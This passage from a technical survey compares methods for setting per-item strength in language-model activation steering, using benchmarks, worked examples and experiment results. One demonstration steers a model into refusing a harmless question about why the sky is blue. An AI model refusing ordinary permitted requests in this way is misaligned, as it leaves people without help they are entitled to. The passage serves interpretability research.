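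Syed's full-strength edits did better than Astra's when the model had up to 16,000 tokens per problem, scoring 39.5% against 6.7% at 4,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, Astra's edit led with 52.1% against about 46%. Combining Astra's edit with one of Syed's at half strength gave 62.2%, so the two seem to fix partly different problems. The edits also differ in their layers, directions and fitting methods, so isolating the effect of Astra's per-token strength would require comparing it with a constant push along the same direction at the same two layers, at the best fixed strength.

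## Setting the strength of each item by search, limits or outside ratings

Some methods set a per-item strength without a probe for the target property. They push each hidden state as far as a limit allows, try several strengths and compare the results, or take a rating or a target from outside the model. All of them still need a steering vector fitted to examples, and most need other fitted parts.

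### Staying close to the positive examples

Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Steering*, steer each hidden state as far as possible without leaving the region where positive examples lie. They fit the method, IDS, in four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts and sort them by whether it shows the target behaviour without steering. At each layer, record the hidden state of the last prompt token and take the mean difference between the two groups as the steering vector v.
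2. Apply PCA to all the recorded states and keep enough components to explain 40% of the variance.
3. Measure how far each positive example lies from the positive average. The measure is Mahalanobis distance, which counts distance in units of the data's spread in each direction. The limit ε is the 95th percentile of these distances.
4. Test v as a classifier on the same examples, and steer only at layers where its F1 score exceeds 0.7. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are truly positive) and recall (the share of positives that get flagged).

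In use, IDS calculates a new strength at every token and every selected layer. Let z be the hidden state's position relative to the positive average, after PCA and in units of spread, and let u be the steering vector in the same units. The steered state must satisfy ‖z + a u‖ ≤ ε, and the largest a that does so is

a = [−z·u + √((z·u)² − ‖u‖²(‖z‖² − ε²))] / ‖u‖²

If the number under the root is negative, no strength brings the state within the limit. IDS then uses a = −z·u/‖u‖², which brings the state as close to the limit as possible. The calculation needs no extra forward pass through the model.

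Suppose the positive examples centre on (4, 0), with a spread of 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. The steering vector is also (4, 0), and the limit is 2.5.

| Hidden state | Strength | State after steering | Distance from the positive average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.63 | (6.5, 0) | 2.5 |
| (0, 3) | 1.50 | (6, 3) | 2.5 |
| (4, 0) | 0.63 | (6.5, 0) | 2.5 |
| (0, 6) | 1.00 | (4, 6) | 3.0 |

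The state at (4, 0) is already at the centre of the positive examples, but IDS still pushes it to the far edge. MERA would leave such a state unchanged. IDS therefore caps steering but doesn't test whether an item needs any. The cap also covers only the directions that PCA keeps, so a push can make the state unusual in the other directions, which account for 60% of the variance. IDS sets the limit from last prompt tokens but applies it to every token of the reply.

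### Results for In-Distribution Steering

Vogels and colleagues tested Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on seven tasks: spam detection, MMLU and five of the multiple-choice behaviours from Panickssery and colleagues, including refusal and short-sighted rewards. In three further tests, the models gave open-ended replies and GPT-4.1 judged whether the behaviour appeared. The paper uses the steering score that Hedström and colleagues used for MERA, where 1 means steering fixed every failure and a negative score means it did net harm.

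These are averages over the six models, calculated from the paper's results.

| Method | Score, seven tasks | Score, open-ended replies | Perplexity of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.38 | 0.54 | 4.7 |
| MERA, as reimplemented | 0.32 | 0.18 | 7.7 |
| Mean difference, strength 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| Mean difference, strength 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 4.3 |

IDS did best on average, but not consistently. It beat the reimplemented MERA in 22 of the 42 combinations of model and task, tied in 8 and lost in 12. In 7 combinations, the model did worse with IDS than with no steering. On MMLU, Qwen 2.5 7B lost about half of its correct answers under IDS, and both fixed strengths did better than IDS.

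The version of MERA in this comparison omits much of Hedström and colleagues' design. It uses the mean difference instead of an error probe, applies one threshold, calibrated on spam messages, to every task, and cannot abstain. In the open-ended refusal test, its perplexity reached 27.5 in Llama 3.1 8B, and one reply from Gemma 2 2B broke down into repeated fragments. These results probably stem more from using the threshold calibrated on spam than from any weakness in MERA's rule.

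The fixed strengths are also weak baselines, because Vogels and colleagues tried only 1 and 1.5. In the open-ended tests on Gemma 2 2B, fixed steering at strength 1 averaged 0.08 over all layers and tokens. IDS averaged 0.12 on refusal, 0.21 on hallucination and 0.33 on short-sighted rewards, so it steered more overall as well as varying the strength. On refusal, where the averages were closest, the two methods scored almost the same (0.92 for IDS and 0.93 for the fixed strength). The experiment can't separate the benefit of adapting the strength from the benefit of steering harder.

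Vogels and colleagues also varied the settings on Gemma 2 2B. The steering score improved slightly when they loosened the distance limit, as expected, since the score doesn't measure whether the text still makes sense. Keeping 30% to 42% of the variance worked best.

### Limiting the change in the next-token prediction

Another kind of limit applies to the model's output. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, steer agents that carry out multi-step tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website. They build a steering vector for each new task from successful and failed attempts at similar ones. To choose the strength, they take a fixed list of candidates A and use the largest one that keeps the KL divergence from the unsteered prediction at or below a limit ε:

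a* = max { a in A : KL(P ‖ P_a) ≤ ε }

Here P is the model's next-token distribution without steering, and P_a is the distribution at strength a. The rule has no fitted weights. The steering vector comes from examples, and someone has to choose the candidates and the limit.

Suppose that each unit of strength adds 1 to the logit of the token "Sure" and changes no other logit. Without steering, "Sure" has a probability of 0.01 after one prompt, where another reply is very likely, and 0.40 after a second prompt, where no single reply is very likely. The candidate strengths are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the limit is 0.15.

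| Strength | Confident: KL | Confident: chance of "Sure" | Undecided: KL | Undecided: chance of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 1.51 | 0.97 |

The rule picks a strength of 3 for the confident prompt and 1 for the undecided one. The confident prompt gets more because "Sure" has a tiny probability there, and multiplying it hardly changes the distribution. "Sure" remains unlikely even at a strength of 3. A KL limit controls how much the prediction changes, so an item that needs a large change will be under-steered whatever strength the rule picks.

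The strength also depends on the direction of the divergence. With KL(P_a ‖ P) and the same limit, the confident prompt would get a strength of 2 instead of 3.

Choosing among four candidate strengths takes one unsteered forward pass and four steered ones. One of the steered passes can also produce the output, so the search adds four passes, or 800 over a 200-token reply if it is repeated at every token. If the divergence always increases with strength, a binary search needs fewer trials, and four would be enough for 15 candidates. This condition holds in the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, where the divergence's rate of change is M̄(a) − M̄(0), which is positive for any positive a, but it isn't guaranteed in real models.

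Zhao and colleagues define the rule for a single next token, but their timings list the search once, before the reply begins, so they probably choose one strength per prompt. The search took 130 milliseconds, longer than any other stage before the reply; reading the prompt took 71. Steering improved their agents, raising Qwen3-8B's average score on four benchmarks from 30.6 to 36.3. However, the fixed-strength methods in the comparison also used different vectors, so we can't attribute the gain to the KL rule.

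The rule is a simplified version of Dynamic Activation Composition, which Scalena, Sarti and Nissim introduced in 2024. According to *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), the original method compares the unsteered prediction with the prediction at the maximum strength, using only the most likely tokens. This comparison needs only two extra passes per token. The original method steers more strongly when the two predictions differ more, whereas the simplified version rules out any strength that changes the prediction by a large amount.

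### Spreading a KL budget over a reply

A limit on each token can still permit a large change in the whole reply. The KL divergence between steered and unsteered replies is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so a limit of 0.15 per token allows a total of up to 30 over 200 tokens. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) penalises this total instead of setting a hard limit, and balances the penalty against a reward for good replies. The exact penalty is hard to optimise because changing the steering also changes the text on which later tokens depend, so the paper uses an approximation.

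A fixed total can also have more effect if it is divided unevenly among the steps. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which produce text by gradually refining a whole passage. For small strengths, it approximates the total KL divergence as ½ Σ c_t a_t², where a_t is the strength at step t and c_t determines how much a given strength at that step adds to the divergence.

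Suppose two steps have penalty weights of 1 and 4, where the penalty at each step is half its weight times the square of the strength, and a unit of strength has the same useful effect at both. A strength of 1 at each step gives a total penalty of 2.5 and a total effect of 2. Strengths of 2 and 0.5 give the same total penalty but a total effect of 2.5. Choosing strengths this way requires estimating the penalty weight at each step, which is one more thing to fit or compute.

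### Aiming for a basin

The next method looks for a region where the steered state would naturally settle. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, from the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, published *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* in October 2026. They observe that models often keep writing sensible text after their hidden states are disturbed. They propose that the layers pull disturbed states back towards regions called basins, and that steering works by moving a state from one basin to another.

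To find the basins, the method rotates a hidden state towards the steering direction while keeping its length fixed, and passes each rotated state through the next few layers. It then measures the speed, which is how far the output moves for each small change in angle. The speed is low in a basin, where the layers squeeze neighbouring states together, and high at a barrier between basins.

The main test steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. The steering vector was the difference between the average hidden states of Chinese and English Wikipedia text at layer 16. For each token, the adaptive method sets the strength as follows:

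1. Find the basin that contains the unsteered state.
2. Look along the steering direction for the deepest speed minimum outside that basin, up to a maximum strength, and land the state there.
3. If there is no other minimum in that direction but there is one in the opposite direction, don't steer. This often happens when the output is already in Chinese.
4. If there is none in either direction, use a tuned fixed strength. This happened for fewer than 0.5% of tokens.

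Finlayson and colleagues call the method parameter-free. It has no fitted gate or probe, but it needs the steering vector, a maximum strength, a range of layers and the tuned fallback. The search also takes a lot of computation. Passing one state through four of the model's 32 layers takes about an eighth of the computation of a forward pass, so trying 100 angles would take as much computation as 12 or 13 full passes for every token.

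### How close the basin method comes to the best possible strength

Finlayson and colleagues compared the adaptive method with three alternatives. The untuned version adds the difference between the averages without scaling it. The tuned version uses the single strength that worked best on 1,000 English Wikipedia tokens. The oracle, which serves as an upper bound, tries different strengths on each test item and keeps the one that best suppresses non-Chinese output.

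The tests used 10,000 new tokens from Wikipedia, which resemble the tuning data, and 10,000 from other web pages. The table shows the percentage of times the model's most likely next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese. Punctuation and other neutral tokens make up the rest.

| Strength | Not Chinese, Wikipedia | Not Chinese, other web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
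| Untuned fixed | 17.2 | 18.7 | 59.2 | 58.6 |
| Tuned fixed | 11.2 | 8.2 | 68.1 | 74.8 |
| Adaptive | 10.6 | 6.6 | 69.1 | 77.9 |
| Best for each item | 4.4 | 3.9 | 79.1 | 82.4 |

The adaptive method beat the tuned fixed strength on both kinds of text by small but statistically significant margins. On Wikipedia, using the best strength for each item would cut non-Chinese output by 6.8 percentage points more than the tuned fixed strength does, and the adaptive method achieves 0.6 points of that, or about 9%. On other web text, it achieves 1.6 of a possible 4.3 points, or 37%. Tuning the fixed strength had a much larger effect than adapting the strength to each item, cutting non-Chinese output by 6 points on Wikipedia and almost 11 on other web text.

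The adaptive method's advantage over a fixed strength is larger on unfamiliar text, plausibly because it recalculates the strength from the model's response to each token, whereas a fixed strength depends on the data used to tune it. However, the evidence comes from one language pair in one model, and the test counts any Chinese token as a success, even if it makes no sense in context.

Even with the best strength for each item, about 4% of tokens were in the wrong script. Finlayson and colleagues attribute this mainly to half-finished words, which the model completes in English at any strength.

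In a separate demonstration, the researchers steered only the first token of a reply. Moving that token into a "refusal" basin made Llama 3 8B Instruct refuse to explain why the sky is blue, and later tokens stayed in the refusal basin without further steering. This suggests a simple way to vary the strength within a reply, which is to steer early and then stop. *One Token Can Be Enough* lists three such schedules, with t counting tokens from the end of the prompt:

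- a constant strength for the first k tokens and zero afterwards;
- a linear decline, c₀(1 − t/K), which reaches zero at t = K;
- an exponential decline, c₀e^(−t/τ).

These schedules need no fitted gate and almost no computation, but they treat every prompt alike.

### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Trying every strength on every item takes a lot of work because each trial produces a full reply that someone has to judge. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ask whether the first few tokens show how a trial will end. They combined 150 concepts with 50 prompts and steered each of three models (1.7 to 3 billion parameters) at 45 strengths for mean-difference vectors and 18 for probe vectors, producing about 1.4 million replies. GPT-5-nano labelled each reply as under-steered (the concept is missing), successful, or over-steered (the reply no longer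 answers the prompt). On a sample of 600 replies, its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The suitable range of strengths varied greatly between concepts but less between prompts, so setting one strength per concept would already handle much of the variation that per-item methods address.

The predictor, SteerBoost, first generates up to six tokens with steering. It then runs the same tokens through the unsteered model in a single pass and compares the hidden states at several layers. The main measurements are:

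- the cosine between the steered state and v;
- the distance between the steered and unsteered states;
- the cosine between the steered and unsteered states;
- the cosine between the change in the state and v.

SteerBoost also uses the token-to-token changes in these measurements, the length of v, and the strength. A set of decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the earlier ones, turns these inputs into probabilities for the three outcomes.

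Fan, Cheng and colleagues score the predictor by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three outcomes. With mean-difference vectors, the score was about 0.80 for new prompts on familiar concepts and 0.69 to 0.72 on 30 concepts left out of the fitting. With probe vectors, it was 0.68 to 0.74 for new prompts on familiar concepts and 0.65 to 0.69 on the left-out concepts.

The predictor identified over-steering most easily, catching 87% to 93% of cases, but it misclassified 20% to 37% of successes as under-steering. The boundary between under-steering and success matters most for finding the smallest sufficient strength.

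Some of the accuracy on familiar concepts has little to do with the hidden states. A version given only the strength and the length of v reached 0.68 to 0.78 with mean-difference vectors. Since each concept has its own vector, the length can identify the concept, and the trees can learn which strengths suit it. On unfamiliar concepts, this version scored 0.52 to 0.64, while the comparisons of hidden states alone reached about 0.72, so the hidden states carry information that transfers to new concepts.

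The first two tokens accounted for over 75% of the predictor's total feature importance. The direction in which steering moved the hidden state mattered more than the distance.

### Using the predictor to search for a strength

To choose a strength, SteerBoost generates a short opening at each candidate strength and ranks the strengths by their predicted chance of success. It then writes full replies in that order until the judge accepts one. With up to 20 full replies per item, it reached about 98% of the success rate of trying all 45 strengths while generating about 11% as many tokens. It used about 40% as many tokens as a simpler search that starts from the weakest strength and stops at the first success. Results were only slightly worse on unfamiliar concepts.

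The 98% depends on having a judge available while the system runs. A system that has to send its first reply unchecked would rely on the top-ranked strength alone and do worse. Fitting also takes a lot of compute. Producing the labelled replies for each combination of model and vector type took about a day and a half on 15 GPUs, and a new model would need its own set.

*Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) also reduces the search, by drawing a few candidate strengths from a bell curve and testing how much each changes the difference between two logits. The model doesn't have to generate full replies, but the test requires knowing which tokens to compare, so it suits multiple-choice questions better than open-ended text.

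### Strengths from human ratings

The strength can also come from people's judgements about an item. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) does this for scalar implicature, the inference from a weak word to the denial of a stronger one. People who hear "some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" usually conclude that not all pets do, but they rarely conclude from "warm" that something is not hot. An accurate model of human language should therefore draw the inference more readily for some word pairs than for others.

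Cho took 121 word pairs from four earlier studies of human judgements and sorted them into five grades, from A for the strongest inferences to E for the weakest. GPT-4o then wrote sets of three sentences for each pair, one with the weak word (such as "some"), one with the strong word ("all") and one with the inference ("not all"). The steering vector is the difference between the model's representations of the inference sentences and the strong-word sentences. Uniform steering applies this vector at the same strength for every pair, while graded steering varies the strength by grade.

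A sentence counts as showing the inference if steering brings its representation closer to the "not all" version than to the "all" version. The table gives the increase in the share of such sentences, in percentage points, for two of the four models.

| Grade | Llama 3, uniform | Llama 3, graded | OLMo, uniform | OLMo, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83 | 83 | 88 | 88 |
| B | 92 | 79 | 94 | 92 |
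| C | 81 | 30 | 92 | 69 |
| D | 91 | 4 | 97 | 22 |
| E | 94 | 0.1 | 98 | 0.5 |

Uniform steering had a large effect on every grade. In all four models, it added the inference more often in grade E, where people draw it least, than in grade A. This is a clear example of over-steering by a fixed strength.

The pattern under graded steering is weaker evidence because Cho built it in. Grade A gets the strongest steering and grade E the weakest, so the effect would decline from A to E even if the grades had nothing to do with language. Assigning the grades at random would be a useful control. Cho also finds that the order of the items after graded steering correlates with their order before steering (0.27 to 0.39), while the correlation after uniform steering is close to zero. The model's representations may therefore agree slightly with the human grades. But uniform steering pushed nearly every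 item to the maximum, leaving little difference between them to rank, and a lower uniform strength might have preserved more of the original order.

Cho also tests steering only on extracted representations and never feeds the steered state back into the model, so the results don't show how graded steering would change what a model writes.

Once the grades exist, setting the strength takes only a table lookup. A new word pair would need its own human judgements, or a model fitted to the rated pairs to predict its grade, and that model would need testing like any other probe. Each grade also applies to a word pair, so every sentence with "some" gets the same strength, although context can affect how strongly people draw the inference.

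### Searching for a target choice

Social scientists who use language models to simulate people often want a particular degree of a trait, such as moderate caution in an investor. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, define the target as a choice the model should make. In their lottery game, Llama 3.3 70B chooses between a guaranteed 50 tokens of play money and a 50% chance of n tokens. The switching point is the value of n at which it takes the gamble half the time. The unsteered model switched at around 125, while a risk-neutral player would switch at 100.

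The steering direction comes from a logistic probe at layer 48. Its labels are the model's own choices, with risky choices as positives and safe ones as negatives. The researchers set the strength by search, not from the probe's score. They try different strengths, measure the switching point each one produces and keep the one whose switching point is closest to the target. They reached targets from about 30 to 200 tokens, with an average error of about 2 tokens.

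Fan, Murugan and colleagues applied the same approach to two other traits. In the ultimatum game, where the model accepts or rejects a share of 100 tokens, they moved the smallest acceptable offer to targets between 30 and 60, and the effect levelled off at extreme strengths. For creativity, a target of 3 out of 10 produced ideas that GPT-5 scored at about 4.0, and a target of 9 produced 8.2. Raising the target by one point raised the score by only about 0.7 points. They suggest that creativity combines several abilities, which a single direction can't fully control.

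This search sets one strength for each target and keeps it for every question in the game. The strength varies between simulated people only if the researcher gives them different targets. Once the search is done, steering takes no more compute than fixed-strength steering. The search itself takes extra compute. With the 40 simulated players and 35 values of n in the researchers' main lottery runs, testing each strength would require 1,400 choices.

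The small error shows that the search can hit its own target in the same lottery, but an agent tuned to switch at 150 tokens might not behave like a cautious person when buying insurance or choosing a job. Checking this would require testing the tuned agents on other decisions and comparing them with people who switch at the same point.

The researcher has to supply the target. To simulate a real person who has never played the lottery, the researcher would have to ask that person to play it or estimate their switching point from other information, such as age or income. Such an estimate depends on another fitted model, whose errors would carry over into the strength.

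## Experiments on whether a good probe gives a good steering direction

MERA and RAPTOR use the probe's weights w both to measure how far a hidden state is from the target score and to set the direction of the push. Both methods therefore assume that a direction that detects a property well also changes it well, and that an item further from the target score needs a proportionally larger push. Several experiments from 2026 test these assumptions by measuring detection and steering separately in the same models.

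### From the Fisher discriminant to the mean difference

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, by Afshin Sadeghi and Daniel Becker of Fraunhofer IAIS, compares 14 directions, ranging from a probe's direction to the mean difference.

The mean difference, Δμ, joins the averages of the two classes and ignores how widely the examples spread around them. The Fisher discriminant corrects for the spread:

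w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which describes how much each coordinate varies among examples of the same class and which coordinates vary together. The score w·h has the largest gap between class averages, relative to the spread within each class, of any linear score. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

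A hidden state has thousands of entries, and Sadeghi and Becker had fewer examples than that, so their Σ has no inverse. They add a multiple of the identity matrix I, which makes the inverse exist:

w_λ = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ, scaled to length 1

When λ is very large, λI outweighs Σ and w_λ becomes the mean difference. As λ shrinks, the correction for spread grows. They measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, because raw values aren't comparable across models. At the layers they used, τ was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma.

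### The two directions in two dimensions

The worked example with four points had positives at (3, 1) and (5, 3), negatives at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and a mean difference of (3, 2). Within the classes, the first coordinate has variance 1, the second has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The Fisher discriminant is therefore (4, −1), and τ is 1.5.

| λ | Direction, scaled to length 1 | Class separation d′ | Cosine with the mean difference |
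|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher discriminant) | (0.97, −0.24) | 3.16 | 0.67 |
| τ | (0.97, 0.23) | 2.76 | 0.94 |
| 10τ | (0.86, 0.51) | 2.46 | 1.00 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | (0.83, 0.55) | 2.41 | 1 |

The discriminant gives the second coordinate a negative weight, even though positives average 2 units higher on it than negatives. Among the positives, the two coordinates rise and fall together, so subtracting some of the second cancels part of the variation in the first and makes the score less noisy.

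This helps with probing but not with steering. Adding (4, −1) to the negative average, (1, 0), gives (5, −1), which has the first coordinate of a positive example but the second coordinate of a negative one. Adding (3, 2) instead gives (4, 2), the positive average.

The same problem affects a push calculated to reach a threshold. The discriminant scores the class averages at 14 and 4, so the halfway score is 9. MERA's rule takes the shortest route from (1, 0) to that score and lands at about (2.2, −0.3). One could instead read with w and push along the mean difference v, with a strength of

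a = (t − w·h)/(w·v)

This gives (9 − 4)/10 = 0.5 and moves the state to (2.5, 1), halfway between the class averages. The push is 1.5 times as long as MERA's, but both resulting states score 9, so the probe's score doesn't show which one looks more like a real example.

### Comparing directions at an equal side effect

A direction can seem to steer better just because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare all directions at the same level of side effects, measured as the average KL divergence between unsteered and steered next-token predictions on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They steer along each direction at six strengths and interpolate to find its effect at that level. The level is set to the KL divergence that the mean-difference direction produces at a strength of 0.1 times the hidden state's norm, or 0.01 times in Gemma.

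The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer slightly below the middle of each model. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer to a TruthfulQA question and the best false one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds of positive versus negative words after the first words of a restaurant or shop review.

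The table lists the values of λ, in units of τ, at which probing and steering were within one standard error of their best results. The main runs used slightly different texts for the probe and the steering vector, so Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with the same texts for both.

| Concept and model | Best for probing | Best for steering | Best for probing, same texts | Best for steering, same texts |
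|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 1–3 | 316 | 1–3 | 100–316 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 1 | 100–316 | 1–3 | 100 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.3–1 | 3–10 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 3 | 32 | 32 | 100–316 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 3 | 32 | 3–10 | 32–316 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1 | 10–32 | 3 | 10 to infinity |

The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe in every row, and the ranges did not overlap. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference, used as a probe, had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89.

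How well the probe steers compared with the mean difference depends on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. When the same texts were used for both jobs, that gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, so it is a poor reason to choose an intermediate direction by default.

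Most of the truthfulness result can be explained by assuming that only the part of the push along the mean difference changes the behaviour. Directions at the probe end had a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference, and the KL budget allowed a push along them only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard. A cosine of 0.27 and a push 1.4 times as hard, for example, give 38% of the mean difference's effect. This calculation predicted 38% for Llama and 33% for Qwen, where the measured values were 21% and 25%. It was less accurate for Gemma, where it predicted 33% and the measured value was 64%.

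Sadeghi and Becker then repeated the comparison at ten depths in all three models for both concepts, for 60 combinations in total. In 59 of them, the best steering direction either matched the best probing direction or lay beyond it on the side of the mean difference. This criterion allows ties, and the 59 cases are far from independent because neighbouring layers of one model hold similar states. Still, they rule out an unlucky choice of layer as the cause of the main result.

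The KL budget was between 0.0013 and 0.0028, less than a hundredth of the divergence that Li and colleagues accepted. Sadeghi and Becker found the same pattern at budgets from a quarter to four times their own, but the ranking could still change at the strengths people use to alter whole replies. Their probes are also closed-form directions, and a logistic probe fitted with a weak penalty may point in a different direction.

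MERA's successes show that a probe's own direction can be good enough for steering. In DSAS, the probe sets only the steering strength, so it doesn't need to give a good direction. The same is true of the trained "sensing vector" in ZhiW's version of Astra's edit.

### Carrying probes and vectors to another model

A direction from one model can't be used directly in another, because their hidden states have different lengths and different coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts, with no labels for truthfulness or sentiment. If M maps the states of model A to those of model B, a steering vector travels forwards:

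v_B = M v_A

A probe needs the reverse map N, from B to A. The probe's score in A is w_A·h_A, and replacing h_A with N h_B plus a constant turns it into (Nᵀ w_A)·h_B plus a constant. The probe for B is therefore

w_B = Nᵀ w_A

Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred mean differences kept 44% to 93% of the target's own steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases this was less than the probe kept. (Three models give six ordered pairs, each tested on two concepts.)

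The gap is smaller than it looks, because AUROC changes little near its ceiling even when class separation changes a lot. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.96 and the transferred one has 0.89, the transferred probe keeps 85% of the above-chance AUROC but only about 70% of the class separation d′. Measured by d′, the probes kept 65% to 79%, and they beat the vectors in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted text about the two concepts less well than neutral text, which may account for part of the steering loss. Nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive under thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

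Steering one model with activations from another can work well when the intervention replaces the whole hidden state. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took one model's hidden state at the word "France", rotated and rescaled it, and substituted it for another model's state at "Germany". The second model then completed a sentence about Germany's capital with "Paris". Across 12 models, such swaps gave the intended answer in a median of 41% of cases, compared with 55% when the replacement came from the same model. More flexible maps rarely did better than a rotation. With a pure rotation, the two transfer formulas above become identical, so the same formula transfers both probes and steering vectors.

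Both studies moved directions or states between different models. A developer who updates a model has a related problem with probes fitted on the old version.

### Steering towards "I don't know", with and without a gate

Sadeghi and Becker also tested whether a probe can be used to choose which items to steer. They used 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, often about obscure people and works, and told the models that they could answer "I don't know". Each model gave one answer by always taking the most likely token, and five more by random sampling. A wrong first answer counts as uncertain if at most two of the five samples repeat it, and as confident if at least four do. Both groups exclude questions that the model answered correctly in any of the six attempts.

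The steering vector was the mean difference between questions where none of the six answers was correct and questions where at least one was. Abstentions make up 68% to 92% of the first group, so the vector mostly represents the difference between questions the model declines and questions it gets right.

A probe scored each question from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The gated version steered only the questions that scored above a threshold, set so that about 90% of the correctly answered questions would stay below it. The table gives the percentage-point increase in "I don't know" answers. The fourth column is for weaker ungated steering that loses as many correct answers as the gated version.

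| Model | Uncertain errors, no gate | Uncertain errors, gate | Uncertain errors, weaker push without gate | Correct answers, no gate | Correct answers, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 29 | 25 | 7 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30 | 25 | 12 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18 | 17 | 15 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Steering turned many uncertain errors into abstentions, but only 2% to 5% of confident ones. A random direction with the same side effect did this for 1% to 9% of the uncertain errors. A single fixed strength therefore has the least effect on confident errors, which are the most likely to mislead a reader. Those errors might need stronger steering, but the gate would not provide it, because it flagged them less often than uncertain errors.

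Sadeghi and Becker required in advance that the gate keep at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors and at least halve the loss of correct answers. The gate met both requirements only in Qwen. In Llama it kept less than 80% of the gain. In Gemma there was little loss to reduce, since steering lost only 5 of 644 correct answers without the gate and 4 with it.

Comparing the gate with a lower fixed strength at equal cost is more informative than this pass mark. The gate did better in all three models, by a wide margin in Qwen and by 2 to 4 points in the others. However, much of the benefit may not require reading hidden states. A gate based on the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, passed the test in Llama but failed it in the other two models.

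Steering did not help the models find correct answers. On questions that a model answered wrong but got right in at least one sample, steering corrected 11% of answers in Llama and 3% in each of the other models, while a random direction corrected 6% to 9%. Each model had only 33 to 71 such questions.

### Correcting errors on medical questions

Getting a model to abstain is easier than getting it to answer correctly, because the same short reply works for every question. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B more accurate on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams.

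Liu had the model attempt each of 10,178 training questions ten times, reasoning at length before choosing an option. If the model answered a question correctly at least six times, Liu labelled its wrong attempts at that question as overthinking. This label covered 31% of all wrong attempts. It describes inconsistent answers and doesn't establish that too much thinking caused the mistakes.

A probe on the last token of the finished reply told overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. The abstract calls this balanced accuracy, but the body gives a balanced accuracy of 62.3%, and always guessing "other error" would be right 66.7% of the time. Another probe, which separated overthinking from correct replies, reached 81.5%.

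Liu then steered the model on all 1,273 test questions, using 29 configurations of fixed vectors that included mean differences, probe weights and combinations of several directions. None reliably improved accuracy. A vector pointing from each kind of error towards correct replies lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and a vector common to all kinds of error lowered it by 12.1 points. The weights of the 81.5% probe raised accuracy by a statistically insignificant 1.5 points at one strength and lowered it by 3.8 points at double that strength.

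Steering can change individual answers even when the average change in accuracy is near zero. In the run where accuracy fell by 0.2 points, about 142 wrong answers became right and about 144 right answers became wrong. Some of these changes are sampling noise, since the accuracy of unsteered runs ranged from 64.0% to 67.4%.

Part of the failure may come from the test conditions. Liu fitted the vectors on replies sampled at a high temperature (which makes the choice of tokens more random) and tested them at a low one. The model answers most overthinking questions correctly at the low temperature, so steering has fewer errors to fix. However, steering did worse in a check on 300 questions at the high temperature, with a loss of 6.7 points.

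Liu's explanation is that the error direction overlaps with directions the model needs for answering. About 88% of the overthinking vector lay along a direction common to all the error types. Removing the overthinking direction from the hidden states lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. A programming mistake is unlikely, because the same code with a refusal vector increased refusals from 4 to 9 of 50 borderline prompts at the best setting.

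### Gating the medical steering with a probe

In a smaller test on 300 questions, Liu also used a probe to set the steering strength at every token. The probe estimated the probability that the answer would be correct, and Liu applied steering when the estimate was low.

| Steering | Change in accuracy, points | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, fixed strength | −8.0 | 39 | 63 |
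| Only if the estimate is below 0.5 | −3.0 | 37 | 46 |
| Only if the estimate is below 0.3 | +1.3 | 35 | 31 |
| Strength scaled by the probe | +2.7 | 45 | 37 |
| Along the probe's weights, below 0.5 | +0.3 | 38 | 37 |

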